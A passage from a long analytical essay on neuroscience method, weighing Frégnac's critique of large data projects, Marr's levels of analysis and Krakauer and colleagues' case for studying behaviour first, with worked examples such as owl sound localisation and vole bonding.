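where 10 is the cell's normal leakiness, *i* is the strength of the shunting inhibition and *e* is the strength of the excitation. With no excitation, *V* is −70 whatever the value of *i*, so a strongly inhibited cell and an uninhibited one are both silent. Now add excitation of strength 5. With no inhibition the voltage rises to about −47 and the cell fires. With inhibition of strength 30 it rises only to about −62, and the cell stays silent. The two cells were in different states all along, but a record of every spike up to that moment would have shown no difference.

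This example is a good argument against the belief that a complete record of spikes must contain the answer, but a weaker one against collecting data, since the remedy is to measure something else as well. Experimenters know to make that measurement because they have a theory of how currents flow across a cell's membrane, so the example supports Frégnac's view that theory should guide what people record.

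Frégnac sets too high a standard when he asks whether large-scale methods "guarantee" a better understanding, since small theory-driven projects can't guarantee that either. A fairer test is whether a large programme is more likely to improve understanding than other uses of the same money.

### Promises and institutions

Frégnac's sociological claim begins with the "economy of promises", a phrase he takes from earlier writers on technology. In such an economy, scientists justify a project by the benefits it will bring, as though these were already certain, instead of by its evidence and methods, as they ordinarily would. He thinks this favours ambitious goals that politicians and the public can grasp, and risks creating a "techno-science" bubble to the detriment of slower, more varied research. According to a summary on Le blog de Ben Ari, he also warned in the review that very large projects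 dry up funding for other approaches.

*Progress and ongoing conceptual challenges "on the way to integrative human neuroscience"*, a 2026 review, also expects big science to give non-scientific arguments more weight in choosing aims and strategies, because it depends on decisions by major political or industrial institutions. This is a plausible argument from incentives, but small grants create incentives too. A young researcher who needs results within three years may choose a safe question. Showing that large programmes distort choices more would require comparing the range of topics and methods that scientists pursued with and without them. Frégnac mostly offers an insider's history, and he noted in 2023 that he knew of no independent quantitative study of how collaborations had changed over the life of the Human Brain Project.

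### What he recommends instead

In 2018 Frégnac recommended that researchers identify the bottlenecks precisely before industrialising anything, explore several theory-driven roadmaps in parallel, and develop new tools across disciplines. His 2023 essay gives a more detailed plan, in which researchers would agree on a few hard problems that need people from several disciplines. Theorists would help define each dataset from the start, and a separate group would work full-time on combining the findings into a theory with testable predictions.

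The programme Frégnac suggests is still large, with 10 to 20 teams of 5 to 20 laboratories or experienced researchers each, or 50 to 400 in all. He objects less to size than to committing everyone to one plan before anyone knows whether it is the right one.

Whether several small programmes are better than one large one depends on how much a smaller budget reduces each programme's chance of success. Suppose a single big project has a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough. If ten projects with a tenth of the money each have a 5 per cent chance, and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. If each has only a 0.5 per cent chance, because the problem needs one expensive instrument or one complete map, the combined chance is about 5 per cent. Frégnac thinks most questions about the mind are like the first case, because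 he believes breakthroughs tend to come from unpredictable directions.

Frégnac accepts that some problems are of the second kind. He says that exhaustive mapping may work for simple nervous systems and that it had succeeded in the fruit fly, and he calls the Allen Institute's mouse brain atlas a state-of-the-art resource. He supports large flagship projects in principle, and admits that he and many colleagues had hoped the detailed, bottom-up phase of the Human Brain Project would reveal something unexpected.

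The International Brain Laboratory is the closest thing to a test of Frégnac's advice. Its 22 laboratories use a single task and shared standards, and theorists are involved in the work. Starting with a shared question made the data far easier to compare but did not produce a theory of how mice make decisions.

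## Marr's case that the theory of the task must come first

Frégnac wants theory to guide what neuroscientists record, but he leaves open what kind of theory they should start with. The British neuroscientist David Marr had proposed an answer decades earlier. In *Vision* (1982), published two years after his death, he argued that researchers should work out what problem a part of the brain solves before they ask how its neurons solve it. If he was right, neuroscience is limited by concepts, and the ones it needs most are good descriptions of tasks.

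### The cash register

In the book's opening chapter, *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), Marr explains his three levels with a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he calls computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. The machine adds prices, and Marr shows that adding is appropriate by listing what shoppers expect of a bill:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price alone.
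- The order in which goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each does not affect the total.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr turns these expectations into four mathematical properties (a zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses) and says that they define addition, but they are not quite enough. A rule that combined prices *a* and *b* into the cube root of *a*<sup>3</sup> + *b*<sup>3</sup> would also have all four, yet a $3 item and a $4 item would together cost about $4.50. The list needs another condition, for example that any number of one-cent sweets costs that number of cents. Anyone would notice the mistake at a checkout, but it would be much harder to notice in a theory of a brain area, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

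The middle level covers how the machine represents numbers and what procedure, or algorithm, it follows. Suppose a bill stands at 27 cents and the customer adds a 15-cent item. One till works in columns, as children learn to do. It adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2, carries 1, and reaches 42. Another till sets two counters to 27 and 15, then repeatedly raises the first by one and lowers the second by one. After 15 steps, the second counter is at zero and the first is at 42. An engineer who recorded every voltage would see a short calculation with one carry in the first till and 15 nearly identical steps in the second, and she might conclude that the machines did different jobs.

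She could also make the opposite mistake and assume that two machines do the same task because their circuits behave identically. A theatre might use the same pair of counters to follow 15 people from a queue into a hall that already holds 27. The voltages would all match those in the second till, but this machine keeps track of where people are. To tell the two apart, the engineer would have to find out what sets the counters and what people do with the result.

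The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil and a till with transistors may follow the same column procedure, and Marr mentions a noughts-and-crosses machine that two programmers built from wooden construction toys. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

Marr's argument never depended on the number of levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) listed four, with mechanisms such as adders and memories between the algorithm and the basic components, while *Representing Visual Information* used two.

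Marr's central claim is about the order of discovery. He wrote in 1982 that an algorithm is "likely to be understood more readily" from the problem it solves than from the mechanism that carries it out. In the next paragraph he makes a much stronger claim, comparing the attempt to explain perception from neurons alone to the attempt to explain how birds fly from feathers alone, and says that "it just cannot be done". But this applies only to people who study neurons alone, so a physiologist who also studies behaviour could accept it and still prefer to start with the neurons.

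### From the cerebellum to vision

Marr had started with neurons himself. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. He argued from its regular wiring that it stores motor skills, and that each of its 15 million Purkinje cells, which are large neurons, could learn more than 200 patterns of input.

In 1982, Marr still thought something like this might be correct, but the theory had disappointed him. It did not help anyone program a mechanical arm. It implied that a versatile arm would need a large, simple memory at some point, but did not explain why or what the memory should contain.

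Marr saw the same problem in research on vision. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow had proposed that describing how single nerve cells respond to and influence one another is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. Other researchers had found cells in monkeys that seemed to respond to hands. Marr objected that this discovery had not enabled anyone to program a computer to recognise a hand. Even finding a cell that fired only at the sight of one's grandmother, he argued, would show that such cells exist but not how or why the brain builds them.

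This is a strict test of understanding, and it explains why Marr went to an artificial intelligence laboratory. Researchers there had found that seeing was far harder than they had assumed. Edges that matter to a viewer often produce no clear change in brightness in an image, while textured surfaces produce many changes that do not matter.

### What the edge theory explained

Marr's theory of edge detection, which he developed with Ellen Hildreth, illustrates his method. It starts with what viewers need, which is information about surfaces. Their eyes receive only an array of light intensities, but sharp changes in intensity are useful because they usually have a physical cause, such as a shadow, a change of pigment or the border of an object.

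In a row of image intensities that runs 10, 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20, 20, the differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, 0, with a peak where the intensity changes fastest. The differences between those differences are 0, 2, 4, −4, −2, 0, and they switch from positive to negative at the same place. Marr called this switch a zero-crossing.

Real images contain both fine scratches and soft shadows, so the procedure first blurs the image by a chosen amount and then looks for zero-crossings. In symbols, it computes

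∇<sup>2</sup>*G* ∗ *I*,

where *I* is the image, *G* is a bell-shaped blur, ∗ means applying a filter at every point, and ∇<sup>2</sup> adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. It repeats this with blurs of several sizes. If zero-crossings appear in the same place and at the same angle for neighbouring sizes, the theory treats them as the mark of a single physical cause.

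Marr turned to neurons only at this point. The formula in effect compares the light in a small spot with the light in a ring around it, and some cells in the retina do something very similar. One type fires when the spot is brighter than the ring, and another when it is darker. Marr compared the formula's predictions with published recordings of responses to an edge, a thin bar and a wide bar, and found very good qualitative agreement. An edge should therefore lie between an active cell of one type and an active cell of the other. He proposed that simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to lines at a particular angle, detect rows of such pairs.

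Later evidence supported some parts of the theory better than others, as Shimon Ullman, a former student of Marr's, explained in a foreword to the 2010 edition of *Vision*. The approach was useful in engineering, where it contributed to the widely used Canny edge detector. The computational work also showed that simple cells could not reliably detect edges by themselves. But physiologists still often describe the primary visual cortex as a bank of filters, although many suspect that it produces the richer description Marr proposed. Signals from higher areas also seem to affect it considerably, whereas Marr expected this stage of vision to run largely on its own. Ullman judged that a full understanding of the first two visual areas was almost as elusive as it had been thirty years before.

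### Whether the task has to come first

People use Marr's levels to support three claims: that the levels are logically distinct, that the higher ones are easier to discover first, and that understanding lies mainly in the higher ones. The two tills show that the levels are distinct, but that alone gives a laboratory no reason to put off recording neurons. It would have reason to wait only if starting from the task made discovery easier.

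In *The Computational Brain* (1992), the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski argued that finding the brain's algorithms requires studying the brain. They accepted that one can describe an algorithm without mentioning the machine that runs it. But they argued that too many possible algorithms would do each job, and that facts about neurons narrow the choice.

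One of Marr's own examples shows how the speed of neurons limits the procedures a brain can use. A housefly changes the twisting force of its wings about 21 milliseconds after it sees something move. If each neuron needs at least a millisecond to respond, the fly has time for at most about 20 steps in a row. This rules out any procedure that needs more steps in a row than that, however well it suits the task.

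Marr had conceded part of this. *Vision* ends with a conversation between a defender of his approach and an imaginary sceptic, based on lunches at the Salk Institute with Francis Crick and the physicist Tomaso Poggio. When the sceptic asks whether the levels are really independent, the defender answers "Not really", since the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware as well as the task. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues likewise defend analysing the task and its algorithm first, while letting findings about neurons feed back into that analysis. Researchers can use the housefly's 21 milliseconds to rule out candidate procedures, but someone has to propose the candidates first, which takes some idea of what the fly is trying to do.

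The historical evidence that the theory of the task must come first is mixed. Marr pointed out in 1976 that physicists described heat and pressure before they explained them through particles. But in 1953 the structure of DNA suggested to Crick and Watson how genes might copy themselves. In that case the mechanism led to the algorithm, though biologists already knew that genes had to be copied.

Marr's edge theory is weak evidence for putting the task first, because it explained a pattern that physiologists had already found. Stephen Kuffler described the centre-and-ring arrangement of retinal cells in 1953, and in 1966 other physiologists fitted it with a formula very close to Marr's. The theory made a real gain by giving a reason for the shape of the cells' responses, but the clue came from recordings of neurons. Marr himself wrote that there was "no real recipe" for research in his field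 and that the next key might come from a theorem, an everyday experience or a recording from neurons.

Marr's work on depth vision also shows that a theory of the task can leave open which algorithm the brain uses. He and Poggio worked out how the brain could match the images from the two eyes, using the facts that a point on a surface can be in only one place and that surfaces are mostly smooth. They designed one algorithm for this in 1976 and another in 1979. Experiments on human vision convinced them that the brain did not use the first, but they kept the same theory of the task.

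The philosopher John Bickle disputes the claim that understanding lies mainly in the higher levels. He conceded only some of Marr's point, though Krakauer and colleagues cite him as conceding it. In "Marr and Reductionism" (2015), he agreed that the physiologists of Marr's day had described cells without explaining the mind, but argued that molecular neuroscience had since begun to explain it directly. In a typical molecular experiment, mice with a defect in CREB, a protein that helps switch genes on, remember a frightening place half an hour after training but not a day later.

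This experiment identifies a cause of lasting memory, but it doesn't show what the mouse stores or how the mouse uses it. Marr found the same gap in his own theory of the cerebellum. He did not think a theory of the task was enough either. He wrote that a chemist, a physiologist and a theorist would each want a different account of the retina, and that all three must eventually be satisfied.

### Whether brains solve tidy problems

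Marr's sceptic worries that an analyst might give a beautiful description of a task that no animal performs, because neurons might carry out only a "poor man's version" of the ideal computation. Marr agrees that this has probably happened already. His colleague Berthold Horn derived equations for recovering an object's shape from its shading, but people are not very good at this, and Marr suspects that they rely on crude assumptions. He still thinks Horn's work is indispensable background for finding out what those assumptions are.

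The housefly is a clearer case. Poggio and the physicist Werner Reichardt found that a fly chasing another fly uses little more than the target's angle in its field of view and how fast that angle changes. This works if the target is another fly a few inches away, but the fly will also waste energy chasing a distant elephant. They discovered what the fly computes through years of work on its flight. If they had started by thinking about what a fly ought to compute, they would probably have arrived at something more elaborate, such as the target's actual position and speed.

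The same could be true of the mice that turned a wheel towards the favoured side. An ideal mouse would infer when the favoured side had switched. A mouse that tended to choose whichever side had recently been rewarded would also beat chance, without inferring the switch. Experimenters can measure how far a mouse falls short of the ideal, but they still have to find out which strategy it uses.

Marr's main safeguard was to choose tasks that people do fluently and effortlessly, since they could hardly perform reliably without a sound method. He therefore advised against starting with mental arithmetic, because he thought people do not do arithmetic itself well, though he was sure they do something else well when they do sums in their heads.

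Marr also accepted that some systems might have no simple theory. *David Marr on two types of information-processing problems* quotes an earlier paper in which he described problems solved by many processes at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". His example was protein folding, where each of many small influences may be decisive at some moment. That example now supports the case for collecting data. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program trained on a public archive of known protein structures, predicted many folded shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them, though nobody had found a simple theory of how the chain folds. If some brain areas are like proteins in this way, collecting data may be the better way to predict what they do, and there may be no short explanation of how they work.

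Poggio, who had worked out the levels with Marr, later revised them. In an afterword to the 2010 edition, he recalled that his earlier work with Reichardt had called for studying all the levels simultaneously, a point that had almost disappeared from the version he wrote with Marr. He thought that researchers had since mostly explored each level separately, and that theory had not rescued the physiology of the brain as he and Marr had hoped. He now wanted to emphasise the connections between levels and to put learning at the top, above computation. He reasoned that individuals and species acquire their abilities from experience of the world, so an account of how they learn may be deeper and more useful than a detailed account of what they have learned.

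Poggio was not sure that Marr would have agreed. A defender of Marr could reply that learning and evolution both need something to improve, such as success in catching prey, and that specifying it requires a theory of the task. But a goal as broad as catching prey would give an experimenter very little idea of what any particular neuron should be doing.

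## Krakauer and colleagues' case that behaviour must come first

A goal as broad as catching prey becomes useful to experimenters once someone breaks it into smaller tasks. John Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, and four co-authors argued in 2017 that neuroscientists were neglecting this work. They wanted researchers to study closely what an animal does, and divide it into component processes, before looking for the neurons responsible. They considered behavioural research, for the most part, "epistemologically prior", meaning that researchers need its results before they can interpret neural data. Marr had said something similar about theories of the task. The newer part of Krakauer and colleagues' argument was that neuroscientists had mistakenly come to see optogenetics, and other tools for switching circuits on and off, as a source of understanding.

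### What switching a circuit on or off can show

Researchers silence a brain area to test whether a behaviour needs it, and stimulate the area to test whether its activity is enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose mice stop turning towards sounds when an experimenter silences a group of cells, and turn without any sound when she stimulates them. The cells are then necessary and sufficient for turning, but the experimenter still doesn't know what they compute from a sound, or how. Krakauer and colleagues point out that someone could have all these results and still be unable to program a robot to do the same thing. They cite a study of a microchip in which damaging single transistors did not reveal how the chip worked.

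Researchers can draw the wrong causal conclusions from an experiment. Bernard (2020), in *Optogenetics*, recalled that the first researchers to delete single genes assumed that the missing gene had directly controlled any ability the animal lost, when the brain might simply have developed abnormally without it. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives an example involving the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that animals do not need this area to retrieve a memory, and researchers who relied on them might never have discovered that stimulating it can be enough to bring a memory back. Better controls can fix problems like these, but Krakauer and colleagues' complaint would apply even to a flawless experiment, because knowing that a circuit causes a behaviour is different from knowing what it computes.

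They think scientists hide this gap with what they call filler verbs. After silencing a circuit, a researcher writes that it "underlies" or "mediates" the behaviour, which sounds like an explanation but only repeats that the behaviour changed when the circuit did. The paper lists about 20 such verbs and phrases. Some of them can make a testable claim, though. "Regulates" could mean that movement speeds up in proportion to the circuit's activity, which an experiment could disprove. A reader has to ask what the writer means by the verb beyond cause and effect.

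Another problem is multiple realizability, the possibility that a behaviour can be produced in several ways. A researcher who worked out exactly how one circuit produces a behaviour could not treat that mechanism as a general principle, because it might be only one of several. The same circuit can also take part in several behaviours. In a 2026 podcast interview, Jim Rutt's *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer said that he could hammer in a nail with his phone, but nobody watching would learn what phones are for. Similarly, an artificial laboratory task may activate neurons without showing what they normally do.

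Krakauer and colleagues do not think recording more neurons at once solves these problems. They accept that groups of neurons have properties that single neurons lack, but they say that behaviour emerges from groups of circuits in the same way, and so needs study in its own right. They compare behaviour to the flocking of birds. In one computer simulation, flocks form when each bird steers towards the average heading of its neighbours, and nobody could find that rule by dissecting a bird. In The Atlantic's *How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners*, Rafael Yuste replied that the criticism was misdirected, because the missing knowledge is about the circuits between single neurons and behaviour.

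The flock example partly supports Yuste's view. To check whether real birds follow the rule, a biologist would have to track many of them at once, much as Yuste wants to do with neurons. But she would also need to have thought of the rule, or something like it, to know what to look for in the tracks.

### Mirror neurons

Krakauer and colleagues' main example of what goes wrong is research on mirror neurons. In 1992 researchers described cells in a monkey's premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movement, that fired both when the monkey performed an action and when it watched someone else do so. Many scientists reasoned that if these cells signal the monkey's own intention when it reaches for an apple, the same activity must mean that it understands another individual's intention when it watches them reach. They then proposed mirror neurons as the basis of empathy, language and much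 else.

But the experimenters had not tested whether the monkeys understood anything. Researchers could let a monkey watch a person reach behind a screen, towards either a hidden apple or an empty spot, and then check whether the monkey searched in the right place. If it did, they could ask whether the cells' activity predicted its success. Without such a test, Krakauer and colleagues say, "an interpretation is being mistaken for a result". They also object to saying that a neuron understands, arguing that only a whole animal can. Philosophers call crediting one of the animal's parts with that ability the mereological fallacy. Krakauer and colleagues add that studies of patients do not support a role for mirror neurons in understanding actions.

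This example shows that the research needed a behavioural experiment, but not that the experiment had to come first. Physiologists found mirror neurons by recording from monkeys, and they could have tested understanding afterwards. Krakauer told Rutt that mirror neurons have since gone out of favour, though a friend at a cognitive science journal had once told him that a third to a half of its submissions were about them.

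### Three cases in which behaviour helped

The paper also describes four cases in which studying behaviour helped researchers understand the brain. One comes from Krakauer's work on Parkinson's disease, which makes people move slowly, a symptom called bradykinesia. People with the disease have lost cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger, and drugs that raise dopamine partly restore their speed. Doctors can therefore treat the symptom, but this doesn't explain why a lack of dopamine makes people slow.

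In 2007 Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer asked patients with Parkinson's disease to reach for objects at different speeds. If the disease had damaged their control of movement, they should have been unable to move both fast and accurately. The Atlantic reports that they could move quickly just as well as healthy people, but were unconsciously reluctant to. This reluctance could come from a trade-off between benefit and effort. If moving at speed *v* brings a benefit *bv* and takes effort *cv*<sup>2</sup>, the speed that maximises benefit minus effort is *b*/2*c*. Someone for whom effort counts double will therefore choose to move half as fast, though she can still go faster if she has a reason to. Experimenters later found cells in the mouse striatum, a region that receives dopamine, whose activity rose and fell with the vigour of movement. Silencing these cells made the mice move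 less vigorously.

Here the behavioural experiment gave researchers an idea to look for in the brain. They could hardly have started with mice, because mice cannot follow an instruction to hurry. But the question came from earlier research on dopamine.

Another case involves fish that find their way in the dark by producing a weak, oscillating electric field and sensing how nearby objects distort it. Two fish whose fields have the same frequency jam each other's sensing, so they shift their frequencies apart. In 1963 Akira Watanabe and Kimihisa Takeda produced this reaction in a single fish by recording its field, changing the frequency slightly and playing it back into the tank. Researchers could now trigger the behaviour at will, and Walter Heiligenberg later traced its circuit from the senses to the muscles. Krakauer and colleagues call this perhaps the most complete account of any such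 circuit in a vertebrate.

For years afterwards, experimenters distorted the electric field across the fish's whole body. The fish treat such signals as communication, whereas prey disturbs only a small patch of the field. Researchers recognised the difference after tracking hunting fish in three dimensions and calculating what the fish would sense. When they applied small local distortions, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that they had missed. This is good evidence that a poorly chosen stimulus can hide a circuit even from people who know the animal well. It is weaker evidence for putting natural behaviour first, since Krakauer and colleagues concede that the jamming reaction may at first have been studied as a laboratory curiosity, before anyone knew what it was for.

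Besides sound localisation, the remaining case is how people learn to correct their movements. Suppose a computer makes a cursor move 30 degrees to the left of wherever a person points. After practice, she points about 30 degrees to the right. She may have learned 15 degrees of this without noticing and added the other 15 by deliberately aiming to one side, although the result could look like a single process of correcting errors, which many researchers attribute to the cerebellum. Behavioural experiments have shown that several kinds of learning contribute, including a conscious strategy and learning from success, and that the mixture depends on the instructions and on what the person sees of her own movement. Someone who recorded only from the cerebellum could describe its contribution perfectly and still misunderstand how the person solved the task.

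### How owls and gerbils locate a sound

Sound localisation is the most revealing of the four cases, because researchers proposed an algorithm, found a circuit that matched it in one animal, and then found that other animals do something else. The problem is how an animal in the dark can tell how far to the left or right a sound is. One clue is that the sound reaches the nearer ear first. If the ears are a distance *d* apart and the sound comes from an angle *θ* to one side, the difference in arrival time is roughly

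Δ*t* = *d* sin *θ* / *c*,

where *c* is the speed of sound. For ears seven centimetres apart and a sound 30 degrees to the right, the right ear hears it about 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) before the left.

In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for a nervous system to turn this tiny difference into a direction. It needs a row of coincidence detectors, cells that each fire most when signals from the two ears arrive together. The signals travel to them along fibres of different lengths, called delay lines. Suppose there are five cells, and that signals from the right ear take longer to reach them than signals from the left by −200, −100, 0, 100 and 200 microseconds. When a sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds early, the fourth cell receives both signals together and responds most. A sound from straight ahead would make the third cell respond most. The most active cell therefore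 indicates the sound's direction to the rest of the brain.

Experimenters used Jeffress's model to decide what to look for, and in barn owls they found delay lines and coincidence detectors arranged much as he had predicted. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine how anyone could have reached such a full explanation by recording from owls and tracing their anatomy without a theory of the task. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by starting without the theory. A physiologist who found a row of cells tuned to different delays might have guessed what they were for. Jeffress's algorithm also relied on a fact about neurons, that signals take time to travel along a fibre.

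Researchers later found that mammals such as gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and a different circuit. A brain could, for example, have one large group of cells that respond more strongly the further a sound is to the left, and another that responds more strongly the further it is to the right. Comparing the activity of the two groups would give the direction, though no single cell would represent a specific direction, such as 30 degrees. An animal using this method might turn its head as accurately as one using Jeffress's, so an observer might never be able to tell from the head turns which method it used.

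Krakauer and colleagues present the mammalian finding as support for their case because it is a clear example of multiple realizability. They add that researchers might never have identified either solution without a precise account of the task and explicit hypotheses about the algorithm. The finding leaves the theory of the task intact, because gerbils still have to work out a sound's direction from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. Jeffress's model was useful even where it was wrong, because it made a definite prediction that could fail.

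But at the level of the algorithm, data corrected the concept. Research on owls had produced an elegant theory with strong experimental support, and anyone who assumed that it also applied to mammals would have been wrong. Krakauer and colleagues write that the owl's algorithm follows from the details of its circuit. In 2026 Krakauer said that researchers should first work out the possible algorithms and then use neural data to choose between them. This is sensible advice, but it gives physiology a larger role than the paper's summary does, where behavioural work provides understanding and neural experiments test causes. If understanding means knowing the algorithm, physiologists provided some of it when they found out which one gerbils use.

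### When the behaviour is hard to define

Researchers can describe the tasks in all four cases with some precision. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, replies that no formal theory exists to guide experiments on most of what humans and other animals do, so scientists need some other way to decide which behaviours to study and what to measure.

His main example shows how research that starts from a natural behaviour can still go wrong. Biologists trapping wild voles kept catching the same pairs of prairie voles together, while the related montane voles usually turned up alone. This suggested that prairie voles form lasting bonds. To study the bonds in the laboratory, researchers measured how long a vole huddled with its partner in a three-chambered box, and years of work with this test linked bonding to the hormone oxytocin. In 2023 a team bred prairie voles without the main receptor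 for oxytocin, and initially reported that these voles preferred their partners about as much as other voles did.

A follow-up found that the animals without the receptor showed no clear preference after six hours with a partner, but showed one after five days. The standard test had missed the difference because it was run too late. About half the pups of mothers without the receptor survived, compared with nearly all the pups of normal mothers. Froemke concludes that the test captures only one or two aspects of a complicated relationship. Krakauer could reply that the voles' behaviour needed finer analysis, which is what he has been asking for. But researchers discovered how coarse their measure was only through a genetic intervention.

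Froemke also questions the paper's preference for natural behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues say that scientists should not call an animal's response a behaviour until they have shown that the response matters to the animal's life in the wild. By this standard, it is unclear whether it counts as behaviour when a mouse turns a wheel to move a patch on a screen, as in the International Brain Laboratory's task. Froemke argues that the laboratory is now the native habitat of common laboratory mice, and that humans may have no native habitat.

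Unnatural experiments can also be informative. In 1998 four people wore silicone moulds in their ears for six weeks, which changed how sounds from above and below reached the eardrum. At first they were very poor at judging how high up a sound came from. They recovered over several weeks, and when they took the moulds out they could still locate sounds normally straight away. The experimenters concluded that the brain can store more than one map of auditory space and switch between them. This discovery was purely behavioural, which supports Krakauer's respect for behaviour, but it came from an artificial change with no obvious counterpart in nature.

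In the Simons Foundation's *How Natural Should Laboratory Behavior Be?* (2018), the neuroscientist Anne Churchland offers a more flexible standard. She rates a task on how natural and how complex it is, and on how closely the learned response resembles what the animal would do anyway. Researchers can then trade some of one quality for another, depending on their question.

### Whether the brain should correct the categories

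György Buzsáki goes further and argues for starting with the brain. *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (Buzsáki, 2020) was published almost two decades after a journal rejected it. In it, he says that neuroscientists inherited words such as "attention" and "emotion" from philosophy and psychology, then looked for the parts of the brain that matched them. He imagines an experiment on greed in which scanners show changes in three brain areas. Nobody can say whether the changes reflect greed, selfishness or a faster heartbeat, and he doubts that "greed" corresponds to a single thing in the brain. He wants researchers to begin with well-measured patterns of brain activity and build a new vocabulary for behaviour from them.

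His own field had such a pattern in theta, a rhythm in the hippocampus. Endre Grastyán, who trained him, studied cats and thought theta accompanied turning towards something new, which is a form of perception. Cornelius Vanderwolf studied rats and thought it accompanied voluntary movement. If it accompanies both, perception and action may not be separate categories for the hippocampus. Other scientists also doubt the traditional terms. *Refocusing neuroscience* (Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis, 2022) argues from comparisons of vertebrate brains that their architecture does not follow the boundaries between perception, emotion and memory. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) proposes deriving better categories from the order in which brain mechanisms evolved.

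David Poeppel, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, answered Buzsáki directly. *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (Poeppel and Adolfi, 2020) argues that Buzsáki is too pessimistic about connecting psychology to the brain, and rejects a research programme that puts the brain first. The history of theta gives some support to each side. It shows that a recording can make a familiar distinction look doubtful, but Grastyán and Vanderwolf both had good evidence of the rhythm and still disagreed about what it was for. Settling that required comparing cats and rats doing the same things. Neural data can suggest that a category is wrong, but researchers still have to test any replacement on behaviour.

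### Large datasets of behaviour

Krakauer and colleagues were also wary of collecting huge amounts of behavioural data automatically and leaving software to find the patterns. Researchers can now learn much more from such datasets. Froemke describes a study that filmed 81 killifish continuously from adolescence until death, which is more than any human observer could have watched. Neither size nor food intake predicted lifespan, but fish that were less active early in life tended to die sooner.

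The result is still a correlation, and the films do not show researchers why inactive fish die younger or what their brains do differently. The argument over data and concepts therefore comes up again within the study of behaviour. The Association for Psychological Science's 2017 column *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?* called for large behavioural studies but said they work best when they test a hypothesis. It contrasted a long-running American childcare study, which answered a clear question about whether care by people other than the mother harms children, with the proposed National Children's Study, which it said tried to do everything at once and did none of it well.

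### What the authors concede

The 2017 paper is more moderate than its title. Krakauer and colleagues say that behaviour should come first "in most cases", and they present behavioural work as one of two equally important approaches. They value the new tools and expect findings about neurons to improve theories of behaviour once research is under way. Asif Ghazanfar, a co-author, told The Atlantic that he used the tools himself, but only after spending seven years studying how marmosets call to one another.

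In the same article, Krakauer went further than the paper. He feared that colleagues would agree to do better behavioural studies while carrying on with everything else, and insisted, "You've got to do the behavior first." The evidence supports the paper's version better than his stricter one, because the paper's own cases include a disease whose chemistry was already known and an algorithm that researchers corrected using physiology.

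Replies from psychologists were mostly sympathetic. Parada and Rossi (2018), in *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Psychology Need?*, agreed that describing and disturbing the parts of the brain is not enough, but said that psychology also needs an account of mechanisms. *The primacy of behavioral research for understanding the brain* (2021) argued that a well-designed behavioural experiment can narrow the possible explanations more than many expensive neural studies do, even for questions about how the brain works.

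By 2026 Krakauer was giving large datasets a clearer role. He told Rutt that a connectome is a great thing to have, as long as researchers treat it like a library. Someone with two competing explanations of a behaviour could look up the wiring to see which one it fits. He objected only to the hope that staring at the wiring for long enough would produce explanations. He expected some people to reply that they could get hypotheses from particular patterns of connections, and said he was not fully convinced.

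## The microprocessor experiment and the case that analysis methods are the limit

Researchers can use the brain's wiring, recordings or lesions to choose between two explanations only if they can trust their methods of analysis. Because nobody knows in advance how the brain works, it is hard to tell whether a method has found the right answer. The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik described a way around this problem in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). His school mathematics teacher had told him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he asked how biologists would try to repair a broken transistor radio.

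### The radio

Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers on it a year, yet they seemed to understand it less as they learned more facts. His radio had about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

In his satire, the biologists get funding for a large supply of identical working radios and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles at close range and study the ones that malfunction. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to the aerial, which he names the Most Important Component. A graduate student then finds that some radios play without the aerial but need a graphite part instead, and the two camps argue until someone discovers a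 switch that selects between the two parts.

Once the biologists have catalogued every part, every connection and the effect of every removal, they can replace a part that has visibly burnt out. But an old radio also has tunable parts, and if several are slightly out of tune, the fault doesn't show in their appearance or connections. Lazebnik doubted that his biologists could fix that radio, though any trained repairman could. He attributed the difference to language. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the values that matter, so an engineer can calculate with it and can recognise an amplifier in a device she has never seen. Biologists can do neither with their diagrams of proteins joined by arrows.

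This diagnosis is mainly about missing concepts, and Lazebnik did not test it. His radio stayed broken, partly because he had lost its circuit diagram. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) told a similar story about brain research. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and establishes that the video card is necessary for a picture.

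### A chip with a known answer

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the experiment that the others had only imagined. Jonas's *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* describes the problem they wanted to escape. Researchers cannot tell whether their algorithms will be useful because they lack the data, and cannot tell whether the data will be useful because they cannot test the algorithms. They can break this circle by using a system with a ground truth, an independently known correct account of how it works.

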